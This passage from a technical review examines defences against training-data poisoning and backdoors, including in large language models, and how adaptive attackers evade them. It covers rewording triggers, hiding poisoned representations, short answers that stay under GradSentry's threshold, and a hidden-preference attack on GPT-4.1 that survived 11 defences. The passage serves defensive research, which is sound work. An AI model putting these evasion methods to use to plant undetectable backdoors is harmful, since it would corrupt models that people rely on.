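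With D different coins, each supplies about 1/D of the data, and an attacker can put all the poison on one of them. If 0.1% of the data is poisoned and there are 100 coins, about 10% of the target coin's tosses are poisoned. The error on a chosen input therefore grows with D, even though the spectral filter's bound on the average gradient doesn't grow with the size of the model.

For standard networks, D is at least roughly the number of parameters. At the poison share in the 13-billion-parameter model, Dε reaches 1 when D is about 620,000, far below the model's parameter count, so the theory rules out any useful guarantee for that model. These are worst-case results, and a learner can exploit structure in real data, but a defender who wants a guarantee for particular inputs still has to assume more about the data than the filter's theorem does.

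### What the bias limit still covers

The filter's limit on gradient error is more useful against untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants to ruin a model's overall accuracy has to overcome the clean gradient at every step, which takes the kind of large bias that the filter restricts.

Theory and experiments on clean loss also suggest that small amounts of untargeted poison do little harm. Halder and colleagues prove that if the losses on clean and poisoned data are smooth around a well-defined clean optimum, the loss on clean data generally rises as ε², so a tenfold cut in poison reduces that increase a hundredfold. When they trained language models with random poison, the increase followed a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They didn't measure backdoors, and their poison wasn't designed to get past a filter.

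Lee and colleagues aim their defence, RandEigen, at all attacks that bias the gradients significantly. They accept that an attack might stay within the bias bound, shifting each update only slightly, and still reach its goal, but they leave such attacks to future work. The large poisoned gradients they plotted came from existing attacks, which an adaptive attacker need not use.

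## How filters fare against attackers who know them

Most tests of poisoning defences use attacks that predate the defence. Filters do well in many of these tests, often in settings that no theorem covers. When an attacker designs the poison around the defence, the results are much less consistent and depend heavily on how much freedom the attacker has in the test.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

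A defender can limit how much any example contributes instead of removing suspicious ones. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), after comparing clean and poisoned gradients on Fashion-MNIST. In one experiment, they blended 100 pictures of dresses with pictures of coats, labelled the results as dresses and added them to 10,800 clean images. In another, they put a white square on 1% of the images and labelled those as coats. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed in different directions, and both differences grew as the poison became stronger. The gap in length was also wider when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data, because its clean gradients were small.

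Hong and colleagues tested differentially private stochastic gradient descent, a privacy method, as a defence on linear models, small fully connected networks and convolutional networks. At each step, the trainer shortens any per-example gradient longer than a limit c to length c, averages the results and adds random noise. This halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. Against targeted attacks with many poisoned examples, it forced the attacker to add more. It did little against one strong untargeted attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

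The method's proof doesn't explain these results. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance for failure. With a factor of 1.1, ten poisoned examples can multiply the probability by about 2.6 and 100 by nearly 14,000, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. Hong and colleagues saw benefits even at settings where the privacy guarantee was too weak to be meaningful for one example.

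Clipping has the same weakness as the length check, because a small share of examples with gradients of ordinary length can cancel the clean average if they all point against it. Once every gradient is clipped, lowering the limit further doesn't help, because it shrinks the clean average and the poison by the same proportion. The noise doesn't stop poison that pushes in the same direction at every step either, because the noise partly cancels over many steps while the push adds up.

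### Detectors that look for a separate cluster

Many defences discard training examples that look anomalous. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attackers can beat such defences on simple classification tasks. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues count this result among the failures that led researchers to seek provable guarantees.

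Defences against backdoors often examine the network's internal representations instead, which are the lists of numbers that its later layers compute for each input. These defences assume that triggered images form their own cluster in the representations. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that attackers can remove this separation. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks make poisoned representations resemble clean ones while keeping the backdoor.

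SPECTRE, a 2021 defence, is the closest of these detectors to a spectral filter. It robustly estimates the mean and covariance of each class's representations, rescales every direction by its clean variance and removes the examples that then stand out most. This rescaling is infeasible for full gradients, as discussed earlier, but feasible here because a ResNet-18 represents each image with 512 numbers and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class.

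Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, using backdoors that leave every label correct. SPECTRE cut the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 12%. Three variants of another attack, which selects the images most useful to poison, still succeeded 90%, 56% and 76% of the time, compared with 90 to 94% without a defence. These variants were not designed specifically to evade SPECTRE.

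### When attacks fail for other reasons

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the filter found the poison. Han and colleagues also tested EPIC, the gradient filter from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, which repeatedly drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. They ran it against gradient matching, an attack that alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient resembles that of a mislabelled target. The table shows the results for 500 poisoned images among 50,000, under the smallest of three limits on pixel changes.

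| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 75% | 94.9% |
| EPIC | 19,405 | 58 | 10% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 205 | 19 | 10% | 89.7% |
| SAGE | 844 | 482 | 0% | 89.8% |

EPIC removed fewer poisoned images than random selection would have. A random choice of 19,405 images would have included about 194 poisoned ones. Because EPIC caught fewer than that, the poisoned share of the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.4%. Even so, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%.

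The Deep k-NN row suggests why. Deep k-NN, which flags an image whose label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours, removed only 0.4% of the data and left 481 of the 500 poisoned images in place. Removing so little data can hardly explain a five-point loss of accuracy, so something else probably differed between the defended and undefended runs, perhaps the training recipe. That difference may also have weakened the attack. Training on the unfiltered data with the recipe used for the defended models would settle the question.

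Han and colleagues' own defence, SAGE, did find the poison. It compares each image with 22 that an expert has checked, including two confirmed as poisoned. Those two examples give the defender a large advantage over one who has only the gradients, but a defender facing a new attack may have no confirmed examples.

### RandEigen on poisoned data

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen, the filter that compresses gradients before searching them, on poisoned MNIST images as well as on malicious gradients. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from about 87% to 4%. It also cut the success rate of a subpopulation attack, which aims to cause errors on one group of inputs, from about 93% to 3%, but neither attack was adapted to the filter.

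These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. RandEigen may do well partly because it removes the most extreme gradients at each step, whether or not they are poisoned. That would weaken any attack that tends to produce long gradients, as many existing attacks do.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that RandEigen removes a smaller share of unwanted updates when the unwanted data looks more like the clean data. In the watermarking experiments described earlier, they also varied the watermark's strength while all participants used model-generated text. At a strength of 5, only 0.7% of the marked updates survived. At 1, 21.6% survived, and at 0, where the watermark has no effect on the text, about 60% did.

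With the watermark weakened to a strength of 1, tests could detect it in the model after plain averaging but not after RandEigen, so the 21.6% that survived were too few to leave a detectable trace. These participants weren't trying to evade the filter, but an attacker would look for the strength at which enough poison survives to have an effect.

### GradSentry's test of itself

*GradSentry* reports tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets. With 10% poison, its filter found every poisoned example from four kinds of backdoor attack, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It also found every poisoned example at poison fractions from 1% to 90%. No theorem supports the filter, and on one dataset, WebQA, almost half of the examples it removed were clean.

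The paper tests an adaptive attacker who knows the detection method and the threshold rule. This attacker adds ordinary sentences to the question and keeps the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. Detection was still perfect. The adapted attack remained effective without the filter, succeeding between 66% and nearly 100% of the time.

However, the attacker had to keep the original trigger and the original malicious output, a phrase telling the user to click a link. This was probably a serious restriction, given how the score works. For each example, GradSentry measures how evenly the energy of the output layer's gradient is spread over its 16 strongest directions. The score is 0 if one direction has all the energy and 1 if all 16 have equal amounts.

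Each token contributes one term to this gradient, and each term adds at most one direction. If the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a six-token answer has at most six directions, so its score can't exceed log 6 / log 16, or about 0.65. The default threshold is 0.7, and the thresholds that best separated the data in the paper's tests ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. A backdoor that replaces a correct name with a wrong one could therefore stay below the threshold however the attacker wrote the question. The paper's attacks all add a long phrase to the answer, which gives the gradient many more terms. The filter's perfect record may depend on that phrase and may not extend to other kinds of poison.

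### TraceGuard and the price of hiding

TraceGuard screens the image-caption pairs used to train models that handle both images and text. It doesn't use gradients, but the idea behind it resembles the argument for the spectral filter. A small set of poisoned examples can change the model only if the examples reinforce one another, and Li and colleagues expect this to leave traces that the attacker can't hide without weakening the attack. TraceGuard checks for phrases that recur unusually often, and for pairs with similar images but dissimilar captions, or the reverse. It then removes examples that rank high on several such measures.

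Li and colleagues call the link between influence and these traces an empirical prediction. Unlike the link between a shifted mean and raised variance, it has not been proved. It held up well across 19 attacks, in which TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Li and colleagues also tested random removal, a control missing from the comparison of EPIC and Deep k-NN. For one attack, BadCLIP++, removing the same number of examples at random left the success rate above 87%, while TraceGuard reduced it to about 4%.

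Detecting most of the poison didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate barely moved, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%. The remaining poison, about a tenth of the total, was enough to keep the attack working, which fits the earlier evidence that a few hundred documents can install a backdoor in a large language model.

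Li and colleagues then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it, and the results varied.

- For a backdoor triggered by text, the attacker wrote the target text in two alternative phrasings. TraceGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.
- For BadCLIP++, the attacker changed both the images and the text. Detection fell to 1%, but the attack was now so weak that it succeeded only 8% of the time with no defence at all, down from 87%.
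- Rewording alone didn't hide BadCLIP++ or an attack called MP-Nav, and TraceGuard still found all the poison.

The attacker in the second case gave up most of the attack's strength to stay hidden, as the theory predicted, but the attacker in the first case did not. TraceGuard also missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four of the lower poison rates tested, which were all below 5%, the range that matters most for web data. On data with no poison, it still removed 5 to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several.

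### An attack that survived 11 defences

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a failure of data filtering in *Phantom Transfer*. They fine-tuned several language models, including GPT-4.1, on poisoned versions of a standard set of 52,000 instructions and answers. The models acquired a hidden preference, and none of the 11 defences tried on the data reliably prevented it. These defences included SPECTRE and a language model told exactly how the attack worked.

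Two of these defences had earlier caught every poisoned example in a well-known backdoor dataset. On the new data, neither flagged more than 6% of the examples, about as many as they flagged in clean data.

The result doesn't contradict the spectral theorem, because the theorem needs a large clean majority and all the training data in the main experiments was poisoned. A filter that compares examples with one another would have had no clean ones to use. SPECTRE and the other statistical defences also examined embeddings of each example's text from a separate language model, not the gradients of the model being trained.

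| Test | Model and data | Poison | Adapted to the defence? | Result | Does a theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandEigen, tested by Huang and colleagues | Language models, 160 and 410 million parameters | 6.6% to 30% | No | Over 90% of marked updates removed; about half of all removals clean | Only the 6.6% case, weakly |
| EPIC, tested by Han and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | No | About 40% of data removed, 12% of poison found | No |
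| SPECTRE, tested by Han and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | No | Attacks succeed 12% to 90% of the time | No |
| *GradSentry* | Llama-2-7B on question answering | 1% to 90% | Yes, but with a fixed trigger and output | All poison found | No |
| TraceGuard, tested by Li and colleagues | Image-text models | Varies by attack | Yes | 98.4% of poison found on average; 1% to 100% after adaptation | No |
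| 11 defences, tested by Draganov and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and others on instructions | 100% in the main tests | Built to survive data filtering | No reliable defence | No |

The table includes no test of a spectral filter with a proved threshold on poisoned data designed to pass it. The images that Bouaziz and colleagues built to imitate harmful gradients would be a natural starting point for such a test.

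### Certificates for individual predictions

Other researchers have stopped trying to detect poison and designed training methods whose predictions provably can't change under a limited amount of it. This guarantee, called a certificate, covers every attack of the permitted kind, including adaptive ones. Unlike the spectral filter's theorem, it also applies to the model's answer on a particular input.

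The simplest method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 models choose the winning class and 200 choose the runner-up, the lead is 500 votes. Each vote switched to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so an attacker needs about 250 poisoned examples to change the answer.

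This calculation assumes that one poisoned example always changes a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many examples it actually takes when the attacker can change only labels and the models are extremely wide networks with strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting individual examples closely. In the simplest case, each training label counts towards the prediction in proportion to how similar its image is to the test image, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most.

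Suppose four training images contribute 3, 3, 2 and −1 to a prediction, for a total of 7, and a positive total means "cat". Flipping the first label turns 3 into −3 and lowers the total to 1, and also flipping the second lowers it to −5. So no single flipped label changes the prediction, but flipping two can.

On CIFAR-10, the certificate for an ensemble of ten models covers a median of 219 flipped labels, or 0.44% of the training set, compared with 173 using 1,000 models. The median includes only the test images that the ensemble classifies correctly. The method also certified some predictions of a single model against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, the error shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.22 at a width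 of 1,000. The method also assumes that the images are trustworthy. Strong regularisation can lower accuracy, although the method's accuracy is reported as competitive.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify against attackers who can change images as well as labels. They train many models, each on a small random sample of the data with random noise added, and combine the predictions by vote. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each sample has 100 examples, about 37% of the models train on no poisoned data. With samples of 1,000, almost every model trains on some. Smaller samples therefore strengthen the guarantees but make the models less accurate, and the noise lowers accuracy further.

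Each MNIST experiment used 10,000 trained models, and each CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000. On a simplified MNIST task of telling 1s from 7s, the method certified more than 45% of test images as both correctly classified and safe from a backdoor attack that poisoned 2% of the data. An earlier method certified essentially none beyond 0.5% poisoning. But a program that always answers "1" is right about half the time and poisoning can't change its answers, so certifying 45% is of little use here.

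The certificate also covered only very small changes, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white in each poisoned image and in the test image. In a related MNIST test without a trigger, allowing changes the size of four such pixels removed almost all the benefit of adding noise.

These methods are hard to apply to large language models. The smallest successful attack described in the previous section used 250 documents. The winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes to withstand that many, so the defender would have to train at least 500 models, even if they all voted the same way. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model would give each model about 500 million tokens, or 0.2% of the original data.

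### What a fair adaptive test needs

In a fair test, the attacker knows everything the defender knows except the defender's random choices, and can change any part of the poison that the goal allows. For a backdoor, that includes the trigger and the wording and length of the malicious output. The attacker should also optimise directly against the score the filter uses. Adding ordinary sentences and hoping the score falls, as in the GradSentry test, is a much weaker attack.

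The test should also report how well the adapted attack works with no defence. TraceGuard missed 99% of the adapted BadCLIP++ poison, which would seem a severe failure without the undefended result showing that the attack had lost most of its force. The undefended model must be trained with the same recipe as the defended one. A further run that removes as many examples at random as the filter removes would separate the effect of finding poison from the effect of discarding data.

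Detection also depends on the poison fraction. A test with 10% or 20% poison gives the filter a large group of similar examples to find, while 250 poisoned documents in a training run form almost no such group. The defender should not know the fraction, although RandEigen needs it as an input.

Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting for their targeted attacks, which limits how much we can conclude from a low success rate. Zero successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and this bound applies only to the attack they ran.

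Even if known attacks rarely succeed against a filter, its bound may not be too pessimistic. The bound covers the worst possible attack, which may do more damage than any known one. The bound for block-wise filters could have seemed excessive until the HiDRA attack reached it.

The success rate also doesn't measure the shift in the average gradient, which is all the bound limits. Researchers need to measure that shift to learn how pessimistic the bound is, and they can do so because they know which examples they poisoned. They would have to run the filter with the threshold and stopping rule from its proof, let an attacker maximise the shift using real training examples, and compare the result with the bound.
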